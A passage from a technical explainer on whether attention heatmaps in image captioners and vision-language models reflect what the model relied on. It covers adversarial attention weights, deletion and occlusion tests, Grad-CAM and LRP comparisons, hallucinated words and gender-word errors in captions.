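- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible.

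The adversary results partly support Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, one adversary scored 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model, although their attention weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693. A trained model can therefore make almost the same predictions with very different weights. When the simple network used the adversary's weights, however, its score dropped to 0.700. For diabetes, an equally strong push towards different weights lowered the adversary's own score to 0.690, so how much attention can change without hurting performance depends on the task.

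Wiegreffe and Pinter take the result with borrowed weights as a sign that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. The result is evidence about the words, but it doesn't show what the LSTM used, because a weight can mark a word that is useful to another network even if the LSTM got the same information from a neighbouring word's vector. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary and the toy models of Pandey and colleagues both indicate that correct predictions alone don't determine where the weights fall.

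### Which arguments carry over to images

None of these experiments tested a captioner. Jain and Wallace left out models that generate sequences, and Serrano and Smith warn that a changed decision means little when there are thousands of possible outputs, because almost any disturbance might change the next word.

A captioner probably has fewer workable sets of attention weights than a two-class model, because its context vector has to support a choice among 10,000 words. Consistent with this, shuffling the weights in the text models changed the output more when the model had to pick an answer from a news article than in most of the two-class tasks. A captioner also computes new weights for each word, so a map that works for "dog" may fail for "grass".

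An encoder mixes information between positions, so the attention weight on a position is less informative about the input there than it would be without an encoder. Serrano and Smith found that many more attention weights had to be removed to change a text model's decision when a recurrent encoder, similar to an LSTM, had spread information across the whole text than when a convolutional encoder had mixed only nearby words. Image encoders also mix information. A VGG-19 grid cell draws on its surroundings, and in a vision transformer every patch can draw on the whole image.

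The tests with equal weights and different starting points are easy to adapt to captioning. Training a captioner with every weight fixed at 1/196 shows how much learned attention improves the captions. Training several captioners on the same task from different starting points shows how much the map for "dog" varies between them.

If either the dog's head or its legs alone would be enough for the model to produce "dog", a map that highlights only the head isn't wrong, but it doesn't show that the legs were unimportant.

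### Neighbouring cells hold overlapping information

In an image, attention can move to a neighbouring cell with little effect on the caption, because neighbouring cells often show parts of the same object. This is less true of text, where two neighbouring words can mean entirely different things. Convolution makes neighbouring cells' features even more alike, because the filters that compute them cover overlapping areas of the image. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) shows that neighbouring outputs of a convolutional network are correlated even if the input is random noise, and that the correlation is stronger in a deeper network. *PerforatedCNNs* (2015) uses the overlap to save computation, by calculating a layer's output at only some positions and copying the nearest result to the others.

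Suppose two neighbouring cells on a dog's back have the vectors (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1), where the three numbers represent fur, grass and the outline of an animal. The output layer compares only fur with grass to decide between "dog" and "grass". Three training runs have produced different attention scores. One adds 2.2 for the outline, one leaves the outline out and one subtracts 2.2 for it.

| Effect of the outline on the score | Weight on the left cell | Weight on the right cell | Mixture | P("dog") |
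|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | (2, 0, 0.90) | 0.88 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | (2, 0, 0.50) | 0.88 |
| Subtracts 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | (2, 0, 0.10) | 0.88 |

The probability of "dog" is the same in all three runs, but the bright spot moves from one cell to the other. If the dog's box includes the left cell but not the right, attention correctness is 0.10, 0.50 or 0.90. By this score, one model would seem to attend to the dog far better than another, although they use the same information.

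This example also answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because an attention mechanism could learn each of the three maps. The cells' vectors differ in a number that affects the attention score but not the word, so the model can weight the cells differently without changing the word. If the vectors were identical, the 2015 scoring formula would give them equal weights. Someone could still insert unequal weights by hand without changing the output, but the model could never produce that map itself.

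In the tutorial captioner that resizes an 8 × 8 grid to 14 × 14, each cell in the second column is exactly the average of its left and right neighbours. Moving a weight of 0.6 from that cell to its neighbours, 0.3 to each, therefore turns one peak in the attention map into two but leaves the context vector unchanged. Since the 196 vectors come from only 64 positions, there are at least 132 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the context vector.

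In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers. If a head attends to more tokens than its value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give the same output. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 visual tokens and 128 dimensions per head, which leaves at least 447 independent ways to shift weight among the visual tokens alone without changing the head's output. The head's learned queries and keys still determine one set of weights, so the proof doesn't show that the model would ever use the others.

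Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the head's output. In BERT, a transformer for text, this erased a large peak on the token that separates sentences. The corrected values can be negative, so they can no longer be read as shares of a mixture. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that gives the same result for any two sets of weights that produce the same output.

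Visual tokens in current models are also highly redundant. *Script* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent tokens were the most similar, and that similarity fell up to a distance of about 15 positions, then rose again. In *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept 64 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 visual tokens, choosing ones that differed from a few reference tokens, and the model retained 93.7 per cent of its original performance. Two established methods that choose tokens by attention did worse than random choice at the same reduction. One reason Wen and colleagues give, which also matters for heatmaps, is that two similar tokens can both have high weights although the model needs only one of them. If one is removed, the other becomes more important.

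Sparse attention can make this redundancy harder to see. Sparsemax may keep one of several similar cells and set the others to zero, so the map shows scattered dots on an object. Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, saw this in a model that answers questions about photographs. They added a penalty for differences between the weights of adjacent cells, which favours connected regions. The rank correlation with the human maps of Das and colleagues was 0.33 with softmax, 0.32 with sparsemax alone and 0.37 with the added penalty, while accuracy stayed between 70.4 and 70.7 per cent. The penalty brought the maps closer to human ones, but it would join neighbouring cells whether or not the answer depended on all of them.

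## Testing whether the word depended on the highlighted region

A captioner can write "dog" correctly even when its attention is on the wrong cells. In a deletion test, researchers hide the highlighted region and run the model again to check whether the word depended on it.

### A deletion test for one word

The test keeps the words before "dog" fixed, hides the grid cells with the highest attention weights for "dog", and measures how far the word's probability falls. Hiding any part of a photograph may affect the model's output a little, so the test must also repeat the measurement with other regions of equal size hidden.

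```
before = log p(word | photo, earlier words)
top    = the k cells with the highest attention weights
drop   = before - log p(word | photo without top, earlier words)

repeat 99 times:
    other = a random region with the size and shape of top
    store before - log p(word | photo without other, earlier words)

print drop, the average stored value,
      and how many stored values are at least as large as drop
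```

Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.80 with the whole photograph, 0.20 without the attended cells and 0.76 without a typical random region. Its log probability drops by 1.39 without the attended cells and by 0.05 without the random region. If no more than four of the 99 random regions produce a drop at least as large as the attended cells do, a drop this large would occur at most 5 per cent of the time for a region chosen at random.

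The earlier words have to stay fixed because a model that writes a new caption for the altered photograph may begin with "two people" and never reach a point where "dog" fits. The word would then be missing for reasons unrelated to the step that produced the map.

The random regions should have the same shape as the attended one, because twenty scattered squares touch more objects than a single patch of the same area. Hiding the cells that are brightest in other photographs' maps also helps control for a general tendency to highlight the centre.

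The size of the hidden region also affects the comparison. *AnswerMap* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, hid 12.5 per cent of each image. On one set of questions, hiding random regions of that size changed 8.2 per cent of the answers, but only 3.3 per cent when the regions avoided everything highlighted by any of the tested heatmaps. Some random regions therefore cover the relevant object by chance, and this happens more often as the regions grow. Mann and colleagues hid 30 per cent of the patches, so their drops in accuracy are not directly comparable with these figures.

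Another check is to remove patches when the model is predicting a word that doesn't depend on the image. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) removed the ten patches that their method ranked highest for a caption word and recorded the change in the word's probability. They also paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and removed the highest-ranked patches. The answer's probability hardly changed, so removing patches did not in itself damage the model. In a caption, "of" after "a group" can serve the same purpose.

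Kadir and Sonntag used a similar control when they blocked attention heads from attending to the image. Blocking their best set of heads lowered the correct answer's probability by 0.112 on questions about a photograph, but had no measurable effect on questions that the model could answer from the text alone.

### Hiding pixels or hiding weights

Painting over the dog changes the photograph before it enters the encoder, so the test measures how much the word depends on those pixels through every route in the model.

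Setting the attention weights of the brightest cells to zero and rescaling the others, as Serrano and Smith did for text, affects only the context vector for the current word. If removing the dog's pixels makes "dog" much less likely but zeroing the weights does not, the word depended on the dog mainly through other routes or through neighbouring cells. In that case, the map marks an important region but doesn't show how information from it reached the word.

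### Grey or blurred filling

Hiding a region means replacing its pixels with something else. A grey square removes the dog but adds hard edges that few training photographs contain, and the encoder may respond to those edges. On a chest X-ray, a grey patch can resemble disease. Blurring keeps the average colour and avoids most new edges, but a large dog may remain recognisable, so the test can underestimate how much the word depended on that region.

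In *AnswerMap*, grey filling and blur gave similar results. For questions about text in photographs, hiding the attended region changed 18.8 per cent of the answers with grey filling and 19.3 per cent with blur. Hiding random regions changed 8.2 and 8.7 per cent, respectively.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared grey and blurred fillings on chest X-rays. They hid the area a radiologist had marked and subtracted the effect of hiding a random area of the same size. For one specialist model, the difference was 0.568 with grey and 0.692 with blur. If the grey patch had caused the effect by looking like disease, blurring should have weakened it.

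*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) covered about a third of each image with a soft-edged black window, then compared whole descriptions with and without it. This shows which parts of a scene affect the description, but not which word depended on them. The safest way to test a single word is to grey out the region in one run and blur it in another, and to distrust a result that appears with only one.

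### When two regions carry the same information

If masking the attended region lowers the word's probability only slightly, the model may still have used that region. For example, a photograph may show a dog's head and legs, either of which is enough to recognise the animal. With the head masked, the model can still produce "dog" from the legs, even if it used the head in the original image.

| Visible parts of the dog | Probability of "dog" |
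|---|---|
| Head and legs | 0.90 |
| Head only | 0.88 |
| Legs only | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

If the map highlights the head, hiding the head lowers the word's probability by only 0.05, while showing the head alone raises it from 0.20 to 0.88. The word depended on the dog, but no single part of the dog was necessary.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) replaces strongly attended regions with grey and treats a small resulting change as more consistent with reliance on language habits. This interpretation would be wrong in the example above. Hiding the whole image helps to distinguish the cases, because a word that depends only on the text keeps its probability without the image.

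Enlarging the hole in steps, for instance from 5 to 10, 20 and 40 cells, also reveals redundancy. The probability stays high until the last sufficient part of the dog disappears, then falls. Comparing the whole curve with curves for random regions is more informative than choosing one size in advance.

The opposite test keeps the attended region and hides everything else. It can detect useful evidence in that region even when other parts of the image also support the word. However, a model may recognise a dog in the isolated region even if it wrote "dog" for the full photograph because of the lead and the park.

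### Four other ways to make a heatmap

The model computes attention weights at an intermediate step, before it scores any word. Other heatmap methods start from the word's score, s, and work back to the image.

**Occlusion** hides one cell at a time and records the change:

Oᵢ = s(photo) − s(photo without cell i)

A 14 × 14 grid requires 197 runs of the model, one for the full photograph and one for each cell. The map is built from small deletion tests, so redundancy affects it too.

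**Grad-CAM** takes the gradients of the score with respect to the features, adds them up for each channel k over all cells, then uses the totals to weight the channels:

wₖ = Σᵢ ∂s/∂aᵢₖ

Gᵢ = max(0, Σₖ wₖ aᵢₖ)

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) takes the word's score and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. If a unit j has relevance Rⱼ and computes zⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwᵢⱼ from inputs yᵢ, then input i receives

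Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × yᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ

In practice, a small number added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Positive relevance marks evidence for the word, and negative relevance marks evidence against it.

**Caption-guided saliency** gives the model only one cell and measures how poorly it predicts the word:

Lᵢ = −log p(word | cell i, earlier words)

These losses are then reversed and scaled to span 0 to 1, so the cell with the lowest loss is brightest.

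The 2 × 2 example shows how these methods can disagree. Suppose "dog" and "grass" are the only possible words, and the score for "dog" is the context vector's fur value minus its grass value, which is 1.13. The Grad-CAM and LRP columns treat the attention weights as fixed to keep the arithmetic short. The values in the occlusion column come from replacing a cell's features with zeros and recomputing the weights.

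| Grid cell | Attention | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | LRP | Caption-guided saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Dog's head | 0.60 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Grass | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Dog's legs in grass | 0.33 | −0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

All five maps are brightest on the dog's head, but they differ on the legs. Attention gives the legs a third of the total weight. LRP gives them zero, because the fur and grass values there cancel out. Occlusion gives them a negative value, because hiding the legs moves attention to the head and makes "dog" more likely.

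The other two columns are easy to misread. The empty sky gets a saliency of 0.72 only because grass is evidence against "dog" and sets the bottom of the scale. Grad-CAM sums the gradients over all cells before weighting the channels, so with fixed attention weights its map would be the same wherever the attention fell.

### Saliency from a captioner without attention

In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2017), Ramanishka, Das and colleagues applied caption-guided saliency to a model that has no attention layer. An LSTM reads an 8 × 8 grid of image features row by row, then generates the caption. To make a map, they kept one of the 64 feature vectors at a time and removed the rest, repeating this for every cell.

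The brightest point fell inside the marked box for 50.1 per cent of the phrases in human captions from Flickr30k. A random point would have fallen inside it for 26.8 per cent, and the centre of the photograph did for 49.2 per cent. The brightest point was inside the box more often than the centre for animals (69.0 against 59.9 per cent) but less often for people (60.1 against 64.7 per cent).

The method scored 0.473 on attention correctness. Ramanishka and colleagues compared this with 0.387 for soft attention and 0.433 for the version that Liu and colleagues trained on the boxes. The captioners also differed, so the gap does not come from the heatmap method alone. The result still shows that a model can learn to connect words with places without computing attention weights.

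### What hiding image regions and words revealed

Sun and colleagues compared attention with Grad-CAM, LRP and two methods that produce finer maps, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation follows gradients back to individual pixels but drops the negative ones along the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. They trained one captioner with a visual sentinel and another with eight attention heads. The main comparisons used COCO photographs with a 14 × 14 grid.

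For the image test, the researchers divided each photograph into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and replaced the 20 highest-scoring squares, about 2.6 per cent of a 224 × 224 image, with the average of the training data. The sentinel model then wrote a new caption, and the researchers counted how often the original object word was missing. Across 9,645 object words, replacing the squares that LRP, guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM scored highest removed the word more often than replacing those that attention scored highest.

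The finer maps did better partly because of how the test works. Each attention cell covers four of the small squares, so an attention map can hardly rank pixels within a cell. Its 20 squares tend to fill about five cells, while LRP can pick the most important square from each of 20 cells. Averaging every map over the same grid first would show whether LRP also picks better regions at the coarser scale. The model also rewrote the whole caption, so some words may have disappeared because an earlier word changed.

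The second test removed words instead of pixels, and it has no equivalent for attention maps. When a captioner predicts "field" in "a red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", the earlier word "grass" may matter more than anything in the photograph. Sun and colleagues removed the three earlier words with the highest relevance, left the image unchanged and measured the probability of the next word. They tested only words after the sixth position, so that each had enough text before it. In both captioners, removing the words chosen by LRP lowered the probability most often and by the largest amount. Removing the words chosen by the gradient methods also had more effect than removing random words.

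LRP can separate image evidence from text evidence because it traces the word's score back through the decoder, assigning some relevance to earlier words and some to the pixels. Relevance reaches the pixels through the context vectors of both the current and earlier steps, so LRP includes routes that the current attention map leaves out. However, Sun and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed multipliers, so their maps show how the model used the attended features but not why it attended to them.

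Sun and colleagues also measured how much of each map fell inside the object's box, for about 4,700 correctly named objects per model. LRP, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM generally scored as well as attention or better, except in the model with eight attention heads, where attention scored very well. For that model, they kept the best score of the eight heads for each word, so attention had eight chances at a high score.

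Little of the negative relevance from LRP lay inside the object's box, as one would expect of evidence against the word, but much of the negative relevance from Guided Grad-CAM did. It is therefore reasonable to read a blue (negative) area as evidence against the word in an LRP map, but not in a Guided Grad-CAM map.

### Hallucinated words

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the maps differ for hallucinated objects. They took 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated object words from the sentinel model's captions on Flickr30k and summarised each word's map as a single number. They compared the two groups using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher number than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

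| Source of the number | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.602 |
| Visual grounding probability, 1 − β | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.574 |
| Attention map | 0.560 |

None of these measures is accurate enough to judge a single word. LRP's lead over the grounding probability is negligible, especially since four summaries were tried for each heatmap method and only one for the grounding probability. The peak of the attention map had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than chance, so a hallucinated word can have an attention map about as sharp as a correct word's.

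The researchers also used LRP in training, to strengthen features that supported a word and weaken those that opposed it. In the sentinel model, the precision of frequent object words rose from 53.0 to 54.5 on Flickr30k and from 72.3 to 73.9 on COCO. In the model with eight heads, it rose on Flickr30k but fell slightly on COCO. The gains suggest that the relevance scores contain some useful information but are too small to make LRP a reliable detector of mistakes.

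### AnswerMap's two tests

*AnswerMap* tests attention in current question-answering models and proposes a heatmap of its own. The method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip by itself and asks whether the object or text in question is there. The value of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column:

Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) × pⱼ(column)

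This takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. If two objects match the question, the map also highlights the two empty places where one object's row crosses the other's column.

The agreement test has the model point at an object, then checks whether the heatmap is bright there. Its AUC is the probability that the cell containing the point has a higher value than a random cell. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the best of 36 attention layers scored 0.38 on one set of object descriptions, below the chance level of 0.5. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks. AnswerMap scored 0.82 with the 8 × 8 grid, and occlusion scored 0.65.

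Attention did much better in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, where the best layer scored 0.634, so a finding about one model can't be assumed to hold for another, even in the same family. Agreement with the model's own pointing is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because pointing is a separate task and the model may use other information when it answers a question.

The deletion test is closer to the kind of test needed for captioning maps. The researchers averaged every map over the same 8 × 8 grid, replaced the eight cells with the highest values with grey, and counted how many previously correct answers changed. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

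| Hidden region in Qwen3-VL-4B | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The paper's conclusion that attention fails both tests is too harsh for TextVQA. Hiding the attended regions there changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random ones, so the map contained some information about which regions the answers depended on. It was still a poor guide, because hiding the regions found by two other methods changed far more answers.

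On GQA, attention did no better than chance. The difference of 1.5 percentage points in favour of random regions is at most 12 answers out of 800, so it doesn't show that attention was worse than chance at picking out the important places. Even AnswerMap's regions changed fewer than a quarter of the answers. The position of a dog relative to a sofa may be clear from several parts of the image, while a shop's name usually appears in one place.

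Hiding a region can change a model's answer even when the model didn't need that region to answer correctly. Among the TextVQA questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could answer correctly without the image, hiding the region AnswerMap highlighted still changed 22.0 per cent of the answers. The model may have guessed correctly with no image, but read other text when only part of the image was hidden.

A strong effect also does not prove that the object exists. When models wrongly said an object was present, hiding the region with the highest AnswerMap values changed 69.5 per cent of the answers, compared with 11.2 per cent for a random region. Most of these false answers depended on something in the image, perhaps an object of a similar shape.

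### Attention on chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan built an occlusion map for each X-ray by hiding 256 patches one at a time and recording how much hiding each patch changed the margin between the model's possible answers. They then compared the occlusion map with the attention map using rank correlation.

| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 |
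| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 |

The positive value for LLaVA-RAD is misleading because the model gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1 per cent of cases. Hiding patches therefore had almost no effect for any heatmap to explain.

The negative correlations are weak, and on a second set of X-rays the MedGemma models had slightly positive ones, between 0.05 and 0.06. These results suggest that attention had almost no relation to the occlusion map, not that it reliably marked the wrong places. When only one patch out of 256 is hidden, the model can also get the missing information from neighbouring tissue.

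The comparison with radiologists' markings gave a similar result. On the first set of X-rays, the marked box covered 3.7 per cent of the strongly attended area in MedGemma, while boxes moved elsewhere covered 4.2 per cent and distant random boxes 5.2 per cent. Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers matched outlines of disease clearly better than chance, so the images and outlines were good enough to reveal a well-placed map.

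### Important tokens outside the object

S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, approached the question from inside the vision encoder. They added noise to a photograph, which lowered the model's score for a matching description. They then restored one token's original vector at one layer and measured how much of the lost score returned:

Γ = (score after restoring − score with noise) / (original score − score with noise)

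A value of 1 means that restoring this single vector recovered the whole loss. In CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the correlation between Γ and a token's overlap with the object's box was only 0.062 over 100 examples. For five larger models, the average correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09 under two kinds of damage to the image. Many influential tokens therefore lay outside the object.

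One of the paper's examples is weaker than it looks. The researchers describe a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as poorly aligned with the object. But they calculate overlap by dividing the shared area by the total area the patch and box cover together, so a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence of poor alignment.

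A token outside the dog's box can be influential even when the pixels there are not, because patches exchange information in a vision transformer. The token at a patch of lawn may represent the dog, in which case removing it would affect the word much more than hiding the lawn's pixels would. A deletion test on the pixels is therefore worth running before reporting that the lawn itself mattered.

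### A model that passes

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, got a much stronger result with a separate visual grounder. When the model reaches a point in its reasoning that needs checking, the grounder attends to the image and returns 32 vectors for the language model to use. On questions about small details and relative positions, the full model answered 83.8 per cent correctly. Hiding random regions reduced this to 77.7 per cent, and hiding the regions the grounder attended to reduced it to 36.5 per cent.

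The difference of 41 percentage points means the highlighted regions almost certainly mattered. The questions suit the test because they ask about small details, which usually appear only once in an image. Training also encouraged the grounder to attend to relevant regions, since correct answers earned an extra reward if its attention resembled a map from another vision-language model.

Hiding the highlighted pixels also removes them from the language model's ordinary image input, so the result doesn't show that the information reached the model through the grounder's attention. A separate object detector that drew a box around the right detail might pass the same test, even though it had no part in producing the answer. Testing the grounder's own contribution would require leaving the image intact and blocking only the grounder's attention to those regions.

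### Setting the attention by hand

Another test is to change the attention weights and leave the photograph as it is. Sadler (2020) did this in *Spatial Attention as an Interface for Image Captioning Models*, using a reimplementation of the 2015 captioner. For each of 117,798 marked objects, he replaced the model's attention with a map that favoured the object's box. In one version the new map applied to the whole caption, and in another only to the first few words. In a third, he mixed it with the model's own attention.

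For a photograph of a dog and a bicycle, the ordinary caption was "a dog is sitting on the sidewalk next to a bike". With attention fixed on the bicycle, it became "a bicycle is parked next to a bike rack". The weights can therefore influence what the caption describes.

Such clear changes were uncommon. Fixing the attention for the whole caption changed at least one word in 88.7 per cent of cases, but most of this effect came from replacing the usual maps, regardless of where the new map pointed. Only 52.7 per cent of the captions differed from the one the model wrote with a uniform map. The caption named the category of the marked object in 28.6 per cent of all cases, and in 9.0 per cent of those where the ordinary caption had not named it.

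These rates probably understate the effect attention can have, because Sadler's maps were nearly flat. He gave cells inside the box a value of 1 and all others 0, then applied a softmax, so each cell inside the box received only about 2.7 (e) times the weight of a cell outside. A box of 20 cells received 24 per cent of the total weight, compared with 10 per cent under a uniform map.

Counting only exact category names lowered the rates further, because a caption with "woman" did not count as naming a "person", by far the most common category. Accepting the five words in the model's vocabulary closest to each category raised the 9.0 per cent rate to 21.4 per cent, but this also counted "zebra" as a correct name for an elephant.

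In a small trial with one photograph, Sadler set all attention weights outside a window of 5 × 5 cells to zero. When the window was near the top, the captions mentioned a man standing with a surfboard. When it was further down, they described a surfer riding a wave. A large experiment with such sharp maps would be a better test of how far attention controls the caption. However, it would show only how the decoder responds to unusual weights, and explaining a particular word would still require a deletion test on the original map.

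### When a map passes

A map passes the test for a word if hiding its brightest region lowers the word's probability clearly more than hiding other regions of the same size and shape, including regions taken from other photographs' maps. The difference should appear whether the hidden region is filled with grey or blurred, and hiding it should hardly change the probability of a word such as "of". If the word's probability stays the same without any image, the word does not depend on the image, and the test should stop there.

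When hiding the region has little effect, showing it alone helps to explain why.

| Hiding the region | Showing only the region | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Word stays likely | The region was needed, and was enough by itself |
| Large drop | Word becomes unlikely | The region was needed together with its surroundings |
| Small drop | Word stays likely | The region is informative, but other parts can replace it |
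| Small drop | Word becomes unlikely | The map fails for this word |

The third row is only a partial pass, because it supports the claim that the region contains evidence for "dog", but not the claim that the model relied on this region more than on another.

Showing that a captioner's maps are faithful in general requires testing a random sample of words and photographs, then reporting the share that pass and the average drop for attended and random regions. Running the same test on an occlusion map shows how much the attention map could improve. On TextVQA, attention beat random regions by about 11 percentage points and occlusion beat them by about 41, so the occlusion map is the better choice for finding out what the model needed, even though it takes 65 runs instead of one.

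## Reading the map of a wrong caption

Deletion tests take time, and many people just look at an attention map to find out why a caption is wrong. Xu and colleagues recommended this use in 2015 and printed maps for several wrong captions, including "A woman holding a clock in her hand".

For the same photograph, the hard-attention model wrote "donut" where the other model wrote "clock". Each model's map shows where in the image the features for that step came from, but not why the model chose its noun, because the decoder computes the attention weights before it picks a word.

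One can hide parts of the photograph and compare the probabilities of both words to explain why the model chose one over the other. Suppose the object really is a donut and the woman stands in front of a tiled wall.

| Photograph | P("clock") | P("donut") | log P("clock") − log P("donut") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Object hidden | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Wall hidden | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 |

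Hiding the object makes "clock" ten times less likely, so a map that is bright on the object would probably pass a deletion test. But hiding it also makes "donut" ten times less likely. The decoder named something round because of the object, but it picked "clock" over "donut" because of the wall.

The choice of which word's map to read also matters, because one mistake can cause another. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) ran a captioner twice, the second time blocking it from naming objects that were not in the photograph. The words after the first absent object differed between the two runs 47.3 per cent of the time. In some captions, wrongly naming a "cat" led the captioner to name a "chair" that was also absent. The map for "chair" is then of little use, and the map for "cat" is a better place to start looking for the cause.

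Maps of wrong words fall into four broad patterns, and each has several possible causes.

| Map | Causes that fit | Checks that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Bright on the right object | The features are too coarse to tell two words apart; the decoder ignores a detail in the features; attention averages several objects together | Enlarge the object and run the model again; train a small classifier on the attended feature vectors |
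| Bright somewhere else | The plot is misaligned; a neighbouring cell carries the object's signal; the word came from the surroundings | Check the crop; hide the object in one run and the bright region in another |
| Spread over the image | The earlier words already suggest the word; the evidence covers the whole scene; the object fills the frame | Compare the word's probability with and without the image |
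| Bright spot for an absent object | Something looks similar; the object is typical of the scene; the earlier words suggest it; the spot is an attention sink | Hide the bright spot; see how highly a text-only model ranks the word |

### The right place and the wrong word

Lu and colleagues noticed that their model attended to reasonable regions even when its captions were wrong. The model seemed unable to count or to recognise textures and fine-grained categories. Their evidence is a column of examples, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is.

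One possible explanation for the counting errors is that soft attention averages feature vectors. If three identical dogs each have the feature vector (2, 0) and a weight of one third, the context vector is (2, 0), the same as for a single dog with all the weight. A reader can count three bright spots on the map, but the decoder receives only the average, so it has to get the number from elsewhere, such as a feature that responds to groups.

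Mann and colleagues describe a similar error in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The image showed three baseball players, and the attention map had three separate bright regions, but the model answered "Four" with probability 0.92.

The quickest check for textures and categories is to enlarge the object. If a close-up of the donut makes the model write "donut", the original grid was probably too coarse. If the close-up doesn't help, a small classifier trained on the feature vectors can show whether they distinguish donuts from clocks. If they do, the decoder had the information but didn't use it.

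In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of failure in current models that answer questions about images. People had marked the image region containing the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers, the marked patches received more attention than the other patches, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that a model may still fail because it favours familiar word patterns over the image, or because it underuses relevant information when there is a lot of irrelevant material around it.

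These are averages over many questions, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers came with attention in the right place. The average could be high even if the model missed the evidence in a sizeable number of errors.

They also tested whether highlighting the attended region would correct the answers. On about 100 marked examples, they found the tenth of the layers whose attention best matched the evidence. For each new image, they averaged the maps from those layers, removed isolated bright patches and blurred the result. They then multiplied each pixel's brightness by

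0.5 + 0.5e

where e is the value of the processed map at that pixel. A pixel with a value of 1 stays unchanged, and a pixel with a value of 0 keeps half its brightness.

Highlighting the images raised the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models, with the largest gain, 11.1 points, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. But the highlights for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models came from the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. Those models' gains therefore show that highlighting helps, but not that the models had attended to the evidence themselves.

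The two Qwen2.5-VL and two Gemma 3 models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, a net correction of 11 to 21 per cent of their wrong answers. For these questions, the image contained enough information and the model could use it once the surroundings were darker. Most errors remained, so attention in the right place doesn't mean a model was close to the right answer.

The same check works for one word of a caption. One can keep the earlier words fixed, darken everything outside the attended region and see whether "donut" becomes more likely than "clock". A second run with a different region left visible shows whether the improvement depends on the attended region.

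Attention can fall on the right region or miss it within the same kind of task. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe the differences between two almost identical photographs. In one example, the changed region received hardly any attention. In another, the attention map was bright on the changed region, but the model described the wrong attribute. The researchers regard the second description as a rationalisation made up afterwards. The bright map is weak evidence for this, because the features from that region may not have captured the attribute clearly enough.

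### Gender words and the wrong place

A bright spot away from the object may come from a misaligned plot or from a neighbouring cell. If neither is the cause, the model probably relied on the object's surroundings to choose the word. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studies such errors in captions that call a person a "man" or a "woman". A captioner can learn to write "man" whenever it detects a snowboard, and it will often be correct.

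Burns and colleagues took the gender labels from human captions in COCO. Nobody had asked the people in the photographs their gender, so the labels record how annotators described their appearance. The dataset had roughly three photographs of men for each one of a woman.

Their method, Equalizer, adds two terms to the training loss. For the first, they paint over the people with the average colour of the image and penalise the captioner for preferring either word:

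|P("woman") − P("man")|

The second penalty applies when the people are visible. If the human caption has "woman", the penalty is P("man") / P("woman"), and the ratio is reversed for "man". The captioner can keep this penalty low and still write "person".

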